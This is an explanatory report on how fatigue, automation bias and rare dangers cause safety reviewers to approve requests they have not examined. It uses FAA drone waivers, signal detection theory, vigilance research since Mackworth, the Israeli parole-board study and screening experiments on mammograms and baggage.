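# Automation bias and reviewer fatigue in high-volume safety review

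## What a reviewer does, and how misses are measured

A safety reviewer checks a proposed action for danger before it goes ahead. In many organisations, a few reviewers face a long run of requests, nearly all harmless, and come to approve requests they have not examined. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people perform within technical systems, have investigated why for decades. Two well-known reasons are fatigue, which reduces attention over many cases, and automation bias, the habit of following automated advice instead of checking the evidence.

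In this report, a reviewer is the person or AI system that approves or refuses requests for waivers. A waiver is formal permission to depart from a safety requirement in a stated case. Under NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021), every requirement is binding unless someone with authority formally grants relief, and asking for relief is a normal part of setting good requirements. In its software rules, NASA uses "waiver" for relief granted after a requirement has come under formal change control and "deviation" for relief granted earlier. The reviewer's task is the same in both cases, so "waiver" covers both below.

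### A drone flight to an oil platform

Drone pilots in the United States must normally keep their aircraft in sight. Aviation International News's *FAA Grants First High-seas BVLOS Waiver to Skyways* (November 2026) describes an exception. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed Skyways, a Texas company, to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight from the Louisiana coast to a Shell Pipeline platform in the Gulf of Mexico. The drone will inspect a pipeline corridor on the way and make a mock delivery at the platform.

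Skyways used a new route, Section 927 of a 2024 law. Requesters under it send the FAA their operations manual, emergency procedures, flight history, risk analysis and a safety case, which is an argument, backed by facts and data, that the flight will be safe. FAA staff decide whether the request is eligible, review its safety, and approve or deny it.

A steadier stream of requests arrives under Part 107, the rules for small drones. An analyst claims an application from a waiting list. According to the FAA (2023), the analyst can then grant it in full or in part, deny it, cancel it or ask for more information. The FAA told the White House budget office that it received 3,565 such requests in 2023 and that about four contractors and four inspectors processed them by hand. That is about 450 requests a year per person, or two per working day, which is a manageable pace. Other queues move much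 faster. Software that runs AI agents can hold an agent's action until a person approves it, and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists among its concerns oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

### How a waiver differs from a tumour or a weapon

Most experiments on missed dangers use detection tasks. Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory* uses the standard teaching example, a radiologist searching a CT scan for a tumour. Laboratory versions are often much quicker. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a task in which most pictures in a stream stay on the screen for 800 milliseconds, about one in ten stays for 1,120, and the viewer must respond only to the longer ones. A viewer whose mind wanders for a second cannot go back to check what they missed.

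A reviewer can reread a waiver request, compare it with the regulation, take time to think about it, or write back with questions, so momentary lapses explain fewer misses than they do in the laboratory. Document reviewers are more likely to miss a danger because they skimmed the page that revealed it, or because they read it and accepted the argument around it.

The second big difference is that argument. A waiver request comes from a person who wants approval and chooses what goes into the file, whereas nobody argues for a tumour, and a smuggled weapon has at most someone who hides it. US law deliberately puts the burden on the applicant, who under eCFR's *Waiver policy and requirements* must supply the justification establishing that the operation can be safe. Some of these justifications are slanted. In Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*, an FAA official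 named Meehan describes public safety agencies that "transfer the risk" from their officers to bystanders while arguing that they need the waiver for safety. NASA's requesters must state the change in risk to the public and the crew, but to balance their account they must also attach the findings of the project's own safety authority and, where lives are at stake, the formal agreement of the people who would bear the risk.

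AI has begun to change how waiver applications are written and reviewed. A June 2025 executive order (Federal Register, 2025) directed the FAA to start deploying AI tools to help review and speed up Part 107 waiver applications. *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI*, an industry commentary by Evans, reports that applicants use AI to draft their applications and that FAA policy still requires human review of AI output. Many applications used to be two sentences or less, which made the weak ones easy to spot. A reviewer can probably infer less from an application's fluency now than a few years ago.

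It is hard to check afterwards whether a decision on a flight waiver was right. A biopsy can show whether the shadow was a tumour, and a guard can open the bag, but a refused flight never takes place, so nobody learns whether it would have been safe. A dangerous flight that is approved may still land without incident. If one in every 100 wrongly approved waivers leads to an accident, the other 99 will look like good decisions. An organisation that relies on accidents to reveal its misses will therefore wait a long time, and even an accident does not prove the approval wrong, since safe flights carry some risk too. Experimenters know the right answers because they plant the targets themselves. For waivers, the nearest equivalents are seeded test cases, which are known dangerous cases placed in the queue, and the later verdict of a panel with ample time.

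Jury trials are probably the closest to waiver review of the fields that already use the measures explained below. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists jury decisions among the applications, alongside medical diagnosis and industrial inspection. Like waiver reviewers, jurors listen to advocates, take their time weighing evidence and often never find out the truth.

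### The four outcomes

If every request is either dangerous or safe, and the reviewer either objects or approves, a decision can end in four ways.

| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Request is dangerous** | Hit | Miss |
| **Request is safe** | False alarm | Correct approval |

The catch rate, which psychologists call the hit rate, is the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer stops. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe requests that the reviewer refuses. These two rates determine the rates of the other two outcomes. For example, a reviewer who catches 84% of dangerous requests misses 16%. Psychologists call the fourth outcome, approving a safe request, a "correct rejection" because the observer rightly rejects the idea that a signal is present. That phrase would be misleading for waivers, because the reviewer has approved the request.

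Prevalence is the share of all requests that are dangerous. For real waivers nobody knows it exactly.

The table is simpler than practice, because the FAA can also attach conditions to a waiver or grant only part of it. Anyone scoring reviewers needs a rule for these cases. A sensible rule is to count an approval as a hit if its conditions remove the danger.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer's catch rate can fall because the reviewer has become worse at telling dangerous requests from safe ones, or because the reviewer now demands more proof before objecting. Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the 1950s, measures these two changes separately.

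The theory starts from the impression of danger that a request leaves on the reviewer. Dangerous requests leave a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap: some safe requests look alarming and some dangerous ones look routine. The reviewer objects whenever the impression passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold, measured from the point where the reviewer leans neither way. Stanislaw and Todorov give the formulas:

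d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(16%) is about −1 and z(2.3%) is about −2. Sensitivity is the z value for how often the reviewer objects to dangerous requests minus the z value for how often the same reviewer objects to safe ones. The criterion is the average of these two z values with its sign reversed, so a reviewer who seldom objects to anything gets a high value. Some authors leave out the minus sign, so a reader comparing studies has to check which version each one uses.

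A reviewer who stops 84% of dangerous requests and refuses 16% of safe ones has a sensitivity of 1 − (−1) = 2 and a criterion of 0. A colleague who stops only 50% of the dangerous requests but refuses just 2.3% of the safe ones has the same sensitivity, 0 − (−2) = 2, but a criterion of +1. The colleague can tell danger from safety equally well but wants more evidence before refusing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example of the opposite tendency, in which a person with 98% hits and 50% false alarms also has a sensitivity of about 2 but a criterion of about −1.

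Separating the two faults is useful because they need different repairs. Better information or training may help a reviewer who cannot see the danger, but it will do little for one who sees it and approves anyway. Stanislaw and Todorov cite work on juries in which instructions about reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. They also recall that in the 1940s radiologists were found to classify the same X-ray differently, partly because they used different criteria. Radiologists were then instructed to go through all images with a low criterion first and to re-examine the positive ones with a high criterion. The best criterion depends on the prevalence of what the reviewer is looking for and on how much harm each kind of error does.

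Both formulas assume that the impressions in each group follow a bell curve and that the two curves are equally wide, which may not be true of waivers. Dangerous requests probably differ in what makes them dangerous (one hides a bad test result, another overlooks a way for the battery to fail), so their curve may well be wider. Checking whether the widths differ would require reviewers to rate each request on a scale of several steps, not just approve or refuse it. Such ratings are easy to collect and give a more robust measure of sensitivity.

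### Why an approval rate proves nothing by itself

If 1,000 requests arrive and 10 are dangerous, a prevalence of 1%, a perfect reviewer approves 990 (99%), while a reviewer who never looks approves all 1,000 (100%). Their approval rates differ by only one percentage point. We can add three more reviewers to the comparison, using the results each would produce on average.

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests stopped (of 10) | Safe requests refused (of 990) | Approval rate | Decisions that are correct |
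|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99% | 100% |
| Never looks | 0 | 0 | 100% | 99% |
| Refuses ten at random | 0.1 | 10 | 99% | 98% |
| Sensitivity 2, criterion 0 | 8.4 | 157 | 83% | 84% |
| Sensitivity 2, criterion +1 | 5 | 23 | 97% | 97% |

A reviewer who refuses ten requests at random has the same approval rate as a perfect one but stops almost nothing dangerous. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. A reviewer who approves everything without looking is right 99% of the time, while one who catches 84% of the dangerous requests is right only 84% of the time, so rewarding accuracy would favor the wrong reviewer. Sensitivity ranks them correctly, because it is zero for random refusals and, by convention, for a reviewer who approves everything.

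A low approval rate isn't good evidence of care either. Aviation Today (2018) reported that the FAA had approved only 16% of the 11,345 drone waiver applications it reviewed that year. But nearly 8,000 of the refusals were for incomplete information, and only about 800 were for an insufficient safety case. A clerk with a checklist could have issued most of those refusals. A reviewer who rejected every incomplete application and approved every complete one would look strict but could still miss every danger in the complete ones.

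The catch rate matters most, but it too is insufficient alone, because a reviewer can reach 100% by refusing everything. The false-alarm rate makes this visible, and it also helps explain why a catch rate has fallen. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that a loss of sensitivity lowers hits and raises false alarms, while a rise in the criterion lowers both. When reviewers almost never refuse a safe waiver, their false-alarm rate has little room to fall, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

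Catch rates are also hard to estimate precisely when dangerous requests are rare. A reviewer who stops 8 of 10 dangerous requests might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The formula doesn't work for a perfect score of 10 out of 10, because z(100%) is infinite, so analysts usually enter 95% instead.

Time per case helps here because a computer can log it for every request, dangerous or not. A NASA request must cover ten separate items, so someone who approves it after twenty seconds has not read it, but someone who approves it after an hour may have spent that time on something else. Good figures are scarce. A drone trade group read the 0.65 hours in an FAA estimate as the time an analyst needs, but the agency replied that it was the applicant's time for filling in the form. The 2023 staffing implies a ceiling of roughly four hours per request, if the eight people did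 nothing else and each worked 1,800 hours a year.

Researchers using these measures have traced approval without examination to five causes. The first is the vigilance decrement, in which attention declines during a long session and reviewers detect fewer problems. The second is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of dangerous cases when such cases are rare. The third is alarm fatigue, in which staff respond less and less after repeated false alarms. The fourth is automation bias, in which a reviewer accepts a system's recommendation, or assumes that no warning means no problem, without looking at the evidence. Finally, an organisation can turn signing into a routine in which each person assumes that somebody else has read the file.

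## How attention falls during long sessions

During the Second World War, British aircraft used radar to hunt German submarines over the Bay of Biscay. The radar operators were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched their screens, the more submarines they missed. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. His 1948 report began the study of this decline, which is called the vigilance decrement.

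### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's test kept only the dullest parts of the radar operator's job. A person sat alone and watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface like a clock hand, one step every second, and had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, so about one movement in 100 was a signal.

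People who watched for two hours without a break did considerably better in the first half-hour than in any later one. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes and then declined more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies volume. The same early drop appeared on a simulated radar screen and in a listening test. Broadbent (1957) recounts that the Air Force found a similar drop in its own records of submarine detections.

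This effect is easy to overstate. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals. For signals that stayed still, the loss in detection was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. The losses were larger for moving signals, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. He also complained that none of the studies fully met his standards, partly because few had properly measured how well people detected the signal before the watch began.

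Mackworth then changed the conditions one at a time. Broadbent lists the results.

| Change to the two-hour watch | Effect on detections |
|---|---|
| Two people take turns, half an hour each | No decline |
| After an hour, a telephone call asks the person to do even better | Full recovery, which fades within another half-hour |
| A loudspeaker reports each hit and each miss | No decline |
| Instructions to be especially alert while a marker crosses a danger zone on a map | None |
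| Benzedrine, a stimulant | No decline |
| A dummy pill | None |

The telephone call and the danger-zone instructions both asked for more effort, but only the call worked. A real person interrupted the watch to make it, whereas the instructions were given in advance. A supervisor who tells reviewers to be careful at the start of a shift is probably doing something more like giving the danger-zone instructions. Company may help more, since a later experimenter, Fraser, found that people detected many more signals when he stayed in the room. The benefit of feedback has also held up, most recently in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026).

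### Stricter, less sensitive, or not looking

Mackworth counted detections, which can fall because observers become less willing to report a signal (a higher criterion) or less able to distinguish signals from noise (lower sensitivity). In 1963 two teams used signal detection theory to find out which explained the decline, and they reached opposite conclusions. Klein and Feltmate (2025) trace the debate since then in *The vigilance decrement*.

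Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people's criterion rose during the watch while their sensitivity stayed the same. However, detections had not fallen in that experiment, so there was no decrement to explain. In 1965 they ran another experiment with a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds and was occasionally a little brighter. People answered yes or no to each flash and said whether they were sure. Sensitivity did not fall in this experiment either.

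Jane Mackworth and Taylor had people watch a clock hand that swept round steadily and sometimes paused for a moment. They found that sensitivity fell during the session, even in a forced-choice version, where people must pick one of the options offered and so cannot hold back out of caution.

Part of the conflict came from differences between the tasks. In 1979, Raja Parasuraman sorted the published experiments and found that sensitivity fell only where events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. He then tested listeners with sounds played 15 or 30 times a minute. Some had to notice a tone hidden in a burst of noise. Others heard a plain tone each time and had to remember its usual loudness to notice when it was slightly louder. Hits and false alarms fell in every group, as they would if listeners had adopted a stricter criterion, but sensitivity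 fell only in the group that compared loudness at the faster rate.

In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them, with an average effect size of 0.71, which is fairly large for psychology. In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that many such losses were illusory. Most people in these experiments make almost no false alarms to begin with, so when they become more reluctant to report a signal, the change can be mistaken for lost sensitivity.

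To show this, Thomson's team had people watch a stream of words and respond to four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in lures, the names of creatures without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to decline when they compared responses to animals with those to all other words. When they compared animals with lures only, the decline disappeared, but people still used a stricter criterion for responding. Fraulini et al. (2017) disputed the argument on theoretical and methodological grounds, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson's team ignored large parts of the literature.

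Jerison and Pickett had offered a different explanation in 1963. They pointed out that an observer first decides whether to look at all. Someone who has glanced away, dozed off or started daydreaming reports nothing, whether or not there is a signal, so hits and false alarms both fall.

The usual formulas for sensitivity and criterion cannot distinguish unread files from a change in judgement. The reviewer in the previous section stops 84% of dangerous requests and refuses 16% of safe ones, which gives a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0. Suppose this reviewer starts approving a quarter of the files without reading them. The catch rate drops to 63% and the false-alarm rate to 12%. The formulas now give a sensitivity of about 1.5 and a criterion of about +0.4, although the reviewer judges the files they do read exactly as before. A manager who trusted those figures might pay for training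 in how to spot hazards, when the problem is unread files.

Researchers can separate the three explanations by varying the strength of a signal and plotting how often people report it. The result is an S-shaped line called a psychometric curve. A stricter criterion moves the whole curve sideways, because people need a stronger signal before they respond. Lower sensitivity makes the slope flatter. Not looking lowers the top of the curve, because people who aren't looking miss even the strongest signals.

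McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared 99 young adults' performance in the first and last parts of a visual task and found evidence of all three changes, in sensitivity, in the response criterion and in lapses of attention. Later studies have found less support for a loss of sensitivity. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, reanalysed data from 553 people on another task, and the results pointed to the criterion and lapses. A preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, attributed most of the decrement to the same two causes. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, found changes in the criterion,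 lapses and guessing, but none in sensitivity. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, also favoured the criterion as the explanation.

Klein and Feltmate accept that very low false-alarm rates and lapses can make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't, but they think it unwarranted to rule out real losses in every kind of task. That seems right, particularly for fast comparisons from memory. When someone is reading documents, though, a stricter criterion and unread files seem likelier explanations. An employer could distinguish between these two with seeded test cases that range from subtle to blatant. A reviewer who misses blatant ones late in the day has probably stopped reading.

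### Three theories and their awkward facts

The oldest theory still in wide use is that monitoring drains a limited supply of mental resources faster than the mind can refill it. This fits the finding that performance falls more when tasks are harder or people are short of sleep. Grier et al. (2003) add that people find these apparently easy tasks stressful and demanding. But the theory does not easily explain the effect of Mackworth's telephone call. If the supply had run out after an hour, a request for more effort should not have restored full performance.

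According to underload theories, attention falls because the task is so monotonous that people do it mindlessly and think about other things. Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, tested this with 310 students in a ten-minute online task. The students pressed a key for every digit except 3, and 15 times the program asked them where their attention had been. Between the first and last third of the task, accuracy fell by about 7% and reported mind-wandering rose by about 26%. Students whose mind-wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy (a correlation of −0.48). The correlation doesn't show which caused which, since students who notice their mistakes may lose heart and drift off. Underload theories also fit poorly with the results of Grier et al., who compared two vigilance tasks and found that performance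 declined over time in both, with equally high workload and stress. High workload and stress would be odd if the people doing the tasks had mentally switched off.

A third group of theories treats attention as a choice. In these theories, people weigh the benefit of continuing against the other things they could be doing, and the dull task gradually seems less worthwhile. This explains the effect of the telephone call well, because a call from the experimenter makes the task matter again. It explains the danger zone less well. Mackworth told people to expect more signals there, which should have made attention more worthwhile, but they detected no more than before. Rewards should also help, but Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that they improve performance only briefly.

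Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite the student experiment as evidence for the motivation explanation and against the depletion one. The data only partly support this reading. More motivated students reported less drift over time, and their response times stayed steadier, but motivation made no clear difference to how fast their accuracy fell.

People may also learn during a session that signals are rare and adjust to that, which would be an effect of prevalence. Broadbent questioned this explanation too, because the decrement returned in a second session a few days later, when people already knew how rare the signals were. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory explains the decrement, and Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once, in proportions that vary with the task.

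### Decision fatigue and the parole judges

Judging an argument is very different from watching a pointer, and research on decision fatigue is more relevant to it. Decision fatigue is the idea that making one decision after another wears people down, so that they increasingly choose whatever is easiest.

The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole boards. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges, who spent about six minutes on each case. Two food breaks divided the judges' day into three sessions. The judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time at the start of a session. That rate fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that tired judges tended to choose the default, which was to leave the prisoner's situation unchanged.

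The strength of this evidence depends on the cases having been heard in random order, and Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied the same year that they were not. They learned that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners won about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. A session could therefore end in refusals even if the judges were not tired. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern persisted after they controlled for legal representation.

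Glöckner (2016) showed in simulations that sensible planning by judges could produce part of the decline without any fatigue. Favourable rulings took longer than refusals, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will hear mostly short cases at the end of a session, and those are mostly refusals. The psychologist Daniël Lakens objected to the size of the effect, which he put at nearly two standard deviations. He argued that if hunger or tiredness affected judgment that strongly, everyday life would be visibly disrupted before lunch.

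These objections make the 65-to-zero figure unsuitable for estimating how much worse a safety reviewer becomes over a morning, though the judges may still have been affected.

Later studies in medicine found much smaller effects or none. Linder and colleagues (2014) studied nearly 22,000 visits for respiratory infections at American primary-care clinics. The odds that a doctor prescribed antibiotics were about 26% higher in the fourth hour of a session than in the first. This increase is modest, and patients who come late in a session may differ from those who come early. Andersson and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by studying a Swedish medical helpline that assigns callers to nurses almost at random. They published their analysis plan in advance, and their data favoured no change in nurses' judgments over a shift. This study deserves the most weight of the three field studies because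 its design avoids the flaw that undermines the parole study.

If tired people do drift, they drift towards the easier answer. For the parole judges that was refusal, and for the doctors it was the prescription a patient hoped for. A waiver reviewer who must justify every refusal to an impatient applicant would drift towards approval. A reviewer who must refuse unless the applicant has proved the case might drift towards refusal, which is unfair to applicants but less dangerous.

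### Requests that stay on the desk

The double jump of Mackworth's pointer was over in a second, whereas a waiver request stays on the desk until the reviewer deals with it. Several experiments suggest that how long a signal lasts strongly affects whether detections decline. Fraser showed people a series of circles and asked them to report the occasional larger one. Detections declined over the session when each circle was visible for one second, but not when it was visible for more than two. Broadbent had people watch twenty dials for a dangerous reading that remained until they responded, and they responded as quickly at the end of the watch as at the beginning. By 1971 he had concluded that detections do not decline when signals do not vanish.

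One exception is Mackworth's simulated radar screen, where echoes lasted four seconds and people still missed more of them over time. Broadbent attributed this to the large search area, which meant people could look at each part only some of the time. A long safety case with one worrying paragraph poses a similar problem. Also, a dangerous reading stays on a dial until somebody reacts to it, but a reviewer can make a dangerous request disappear by approving it, so the extra time helps only reviewers who use it.

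Other findings are more encouraging for people who read at their own speed. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that people perform better when they control the pace, and a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity did not fall over time. They suggest that the high stakes kept the readers attentive, though it may also have helped that a mammogram stays visible for more than a second. The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the decline in attention is largely a product of laboratories, which make people keep watch for no meaningful purpose. Hemmerich and colleagues disagree, pointing to similar declines in drivers of automated cars and in military surveillance.

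A catch rate can, however, stay steady throughout a session and still be low. In Elliott's listening experiments, performance did not decline during the session, but people needed far louder sounds throughout than they would have if they had been expecting them. Adams and colleagues found little or no decline over several hours with complicated displays, but people still missed many signals. A reviewer could likewise be equally inattentive all day.

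Having to act on every case doesn't keep people alert either. Whittenburg, Ross and Andrews gave people an extra key to press for every ordinary jump of the pointer, so they responded once a second instead of just watching. Their detections still declined. Clicking "approve" on each request is a similar activity.

How much of this research applies therefore probably depends on the pace of the work. An FAA analyst who handles two drone waivers a day need not worry much about the half-hour decline. Someone who clears a hundred short requests in an afternoon, each with a single click, has a job much more like Mackworth's. To find out whether such reviewers tire, an organisation would first have to put the requests in random order. If the easy ones come in the morning and the difficult ones after lunch, its records, like those of the parole boards, won't separate the effect of fatigue from the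 effect of case order.

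## Why rare problems are missed more often

People searching pictures for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they can look for as long as they like. Breaks and shorter shifts cannot remove the cause of this low-prevalence effect, because a rested reviewer still faces a queue in which nearly every request is harmless.

### Tools, guns and knives

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published the best-known demonstration that people miss rare targets more often in 2005. Volunteers with no training in screening looked for tools in pictures whose overlapping shapes resembled an X-ray of a suitcase, and they had no time limit. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one. When only one picture in 100 did, they missed 30%, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low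 prevalence effect*.

The volunteers also raised fewer false alarms at low prevalence, which suggests a higher criterion. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, reports that the low-prevalence part took 2,000 pictures and the other part a few hundred. The review gives the low prevalence as 2%, not 1%. At that rate, 2,000 pictures contain only 40 tools, so experiments on rare targets are slow to run.

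Wolfe's group also used X-rays of bags containing guns and knives. In an example from WBUR (2011) based on those experiments, a typical volunteer misses about four of 20 bags with weapons when they are in a pile of 40, but eight or nine when the same 20 are in a pile of 1,000.

The effect may be even stronger for very rare things. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, which may explain some of the gap. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, points out that cancer may be present in one mammogram in 100, while any particular sign of it is ten times rarer. Safety requests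 probably follow the same pattern. An analyst might see a dangerous request every few weeks but see a particular danger, such as a battery that fails only in extreme cold, only once in several years.

### Fifty cancers, read twice

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested specialists in their ordinary work, because volunteers in a laboratory have little at stake. They chose 100 mammograms, 50 with a visible cancer and 50 from women who had shown no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards. Over nine months they added these under invented names to the screening work of a large hospital, where 14 radiologists read them among the scans of real patients. The additions raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added scan. Nine months after the hospital phase ended,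 six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

| | Clinical work (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory session (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. The radiologists missed 15 cancers during clinical work. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were detectable.

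Evans and colleagues admit that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that finding a cancer would not change anyone's treatment. In the clinic, the researchers could not control who read which case, and each case had just one reader, so they treated the whole practice as a single observer. They considered the ideal experiment impossible because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and reading thousands of normal scans in a laboratory would take too long.

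They argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, because people should try harder for real patients than for an experiment. This addresses only part of the problem. A false alarm in the laboratory doesn't send a healthy woman for further tests, so the radiologists had less reason to hold back from flagging a case there, whatever the prevalence. They also knew that someone would mark their answers.

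The 30% miss rate can't be taken as these radiologists' usual rate, because some of the test cases were old scans that a radiologist had originally passed as normal and that showed a cancer only in hindsight. Wolfe calls the cancers "fairly subtle". Still, the figure is within the 20–30% that other researchers have estimated for screening in general.

The formulas for sensitivity and criterion give about 1.4 and +0.16 for the clinical results, and about 1.8 and −0.28 for the laboratory results. The radiologists therefore demanded more evidence in the clinic than in the laboratory. With so few cases, the apparent loss of sensitivity could easily be due to chance, but it could also mean that radiologists ended some searches before they reached the cancer.

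### Objecting and giving up

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that rarity shifts both the criterion for calling an item a target and the quitting threshold, which determines how long people search before answering that no target is present. The criterion and the time people spent on pictures without a target both changed with prevalence. Sensitivity and the time people took to find a target stayed the same. At very high prevalence, people became more willing to call an item a target, and they made more false alarms and fewer misses.

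Eye-movement studies support the idea that people stop searching early. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that searchers look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

People seem to learn when to stop searching partly from their successful searches. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* reports an experiment that controlled how soon people could find a target by secretly inserting it into the display after the search had begun. When targets appeared after two seconds, people gave up on empty displays more than three seconds sooner (about 25%) than people who searched ordinary displays. They also inspected fewer items than when targets appeared after four seconds. By the same process, a reviewer who has only found problems on the first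 page of a file might learn to stop there.

Researchers still disagree about how much each threshold contributes. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects the quitting explanation for searches of displays that keep changing. Habit may also play a part. Someone who has pressed the "nothing there" key a hundred times in a row may press it again before they can stop themselves. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, note that such slips have not worked well as a general explanation. They still seem a real risk on any screen with a large "approve" button.

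For a waiver, the criterion is how bad a test result must look before the reviewer objects, and the quitting threshold is how much of the file they read before signing. An organisation can observe the quitting threshold fairly directly by logging which attachments the reviewer opened. Discussing how much evidence should justify a refusal will not help if the fatal detail is in an appendix that nobody opens.

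### Twenty-nine publications together

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the largest summary of this research. It covers visual-search experiments that compared a low prevalence (1–30%) with a medium one (40–60%), with 62 usable comparisons from 29 publications. Most of the low-prevalence conditions fell between 2% and 5%.

On average, people's criterion was much higher when targets were rare (g = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The sign is negative because the researchers subtracted the low-prevalence criterion from the medium-prevalence one. An effect of 1.80 is very large for psychology, but Hedges' g is measured in standard deviations, so c itself did not necessarily rise by 1.80. Sensitivity showed no reliable change (g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). The criterion shifted more when the gap between the two prevalences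 was wider. The shift was not reliably smaller for professionals than for novices, and neither time limits nor the kind of image made a clear difference.

The criterion shifted more in experiments where people learned after every picture whether they had been right. The extra shift was about 0.97, with a wide interval from 0.08 to 1.86. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this feedback mostly confirms correct "no" answers and so keeps reminding people how rare the targets are. Feedback summaries at the end of a block of pictures had no clear effect, but all six estimates came from one publication.

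Feedback helped Mackworth's observers, but he gave it only for hits and misses, which drew their attention to the signals. When targets are rare, people who get feedback after every picture are almost always told that nothing was there.

The 1.80 figure is probably too high for ordinary work. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals publish small studies only if their results are striking. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are the more likely cause. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, because the original publications gave too little data. They acknowledge that laboratory feedback may exaggerate the effect relative to jobs where people seldom learn whether they were right, and waiver review is one of those jobs. The direction of the shift is much better established than its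 size. Even with the variation between studies, they expect nearly all future experiments of this kind to find a higher criterion at low prevalence.

### The best criterion

It is often sensible to set a higher criterion for rare events, which means requiring stronger evidence before reporting one. Evans and colleagues give the example of a flying saucer, since someone who thinks they have seen one is probably mistaken. Signal detection theory can be used to calculate how high the criterion should be.

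Let p be the prevalence, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. A reviewer has read a request and formed an impression of it. Refusing is the better choice if

(chance that it is dangerous) × (cost of a miss) > (chance that it is safe) × (cost of a false alarm)

Both chances depend on the prevalence and on the impression. Before reading, the odds of danger are p/(1−p). Bayes' rule then multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often dangerous requests leave this impression than safe ones do. After rearrangement, the reviewer should refuse whenever the likelihood ratio is greater than

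β = [(1−p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

To turn β into a criterion, assume as before that the impressions form two bell curves of equal width. Measured from the midpoint between them, the curve for safe requests is centred at −d′/2 and the curve for dangerous ones at +d′/2. The ratio of their heights at a point x works out as e raised to the power d′x. The best criterion is the point where this ratio equals β, and taking logarithms gives

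c = ln β / d′

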